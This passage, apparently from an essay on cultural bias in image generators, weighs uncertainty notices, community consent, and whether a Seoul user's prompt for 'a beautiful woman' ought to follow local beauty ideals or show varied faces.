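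This is better than a wrong image with no warning, but the user still does far more work than someone who wants a white dress and a church. The policy also depends on the generator detecting gaps in its training. A model that mistakes *canjeero* for chapati may produce no signal of uncertainty, so developers would need people from each culture to test it and identify when to show the notice. Some small communities may not want generators to learn about them at all. Participants suggested that a system should then refuse and explain that it lacks permission, which would leave this user without a picture because other members of the community had decided against it.

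In the second case, a user in Seoul types "a beautiful woman" in Korean. The language and location determine almost nothing about how the woman should look. A scorer trained on local ratings might favour faces with double eyelids, pale skin and a narrow jaw, and a local default would then repeat that ideal for millions of users. Replacing American raters with Korean ones would make the default less Western, but it would not remove the pressure about appearance that the youngest South Korean evaluator in *Back to the Communities* described.

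The combined policy would show women with different eyelids, skin tones and ages, and apply what the system has learned about the user's taste only to the portraits' style. A user who wants double eyelids could ask for them. But if most people in Seoul prefer the narrower ideal, a policy meant to show respect would override local taste, and the company imposing it may be foreign. Consulting Koreans of different ages would give the decision a better basis, but those who wanted the narrower default could still reasonably complain that the company had ignored the majority.
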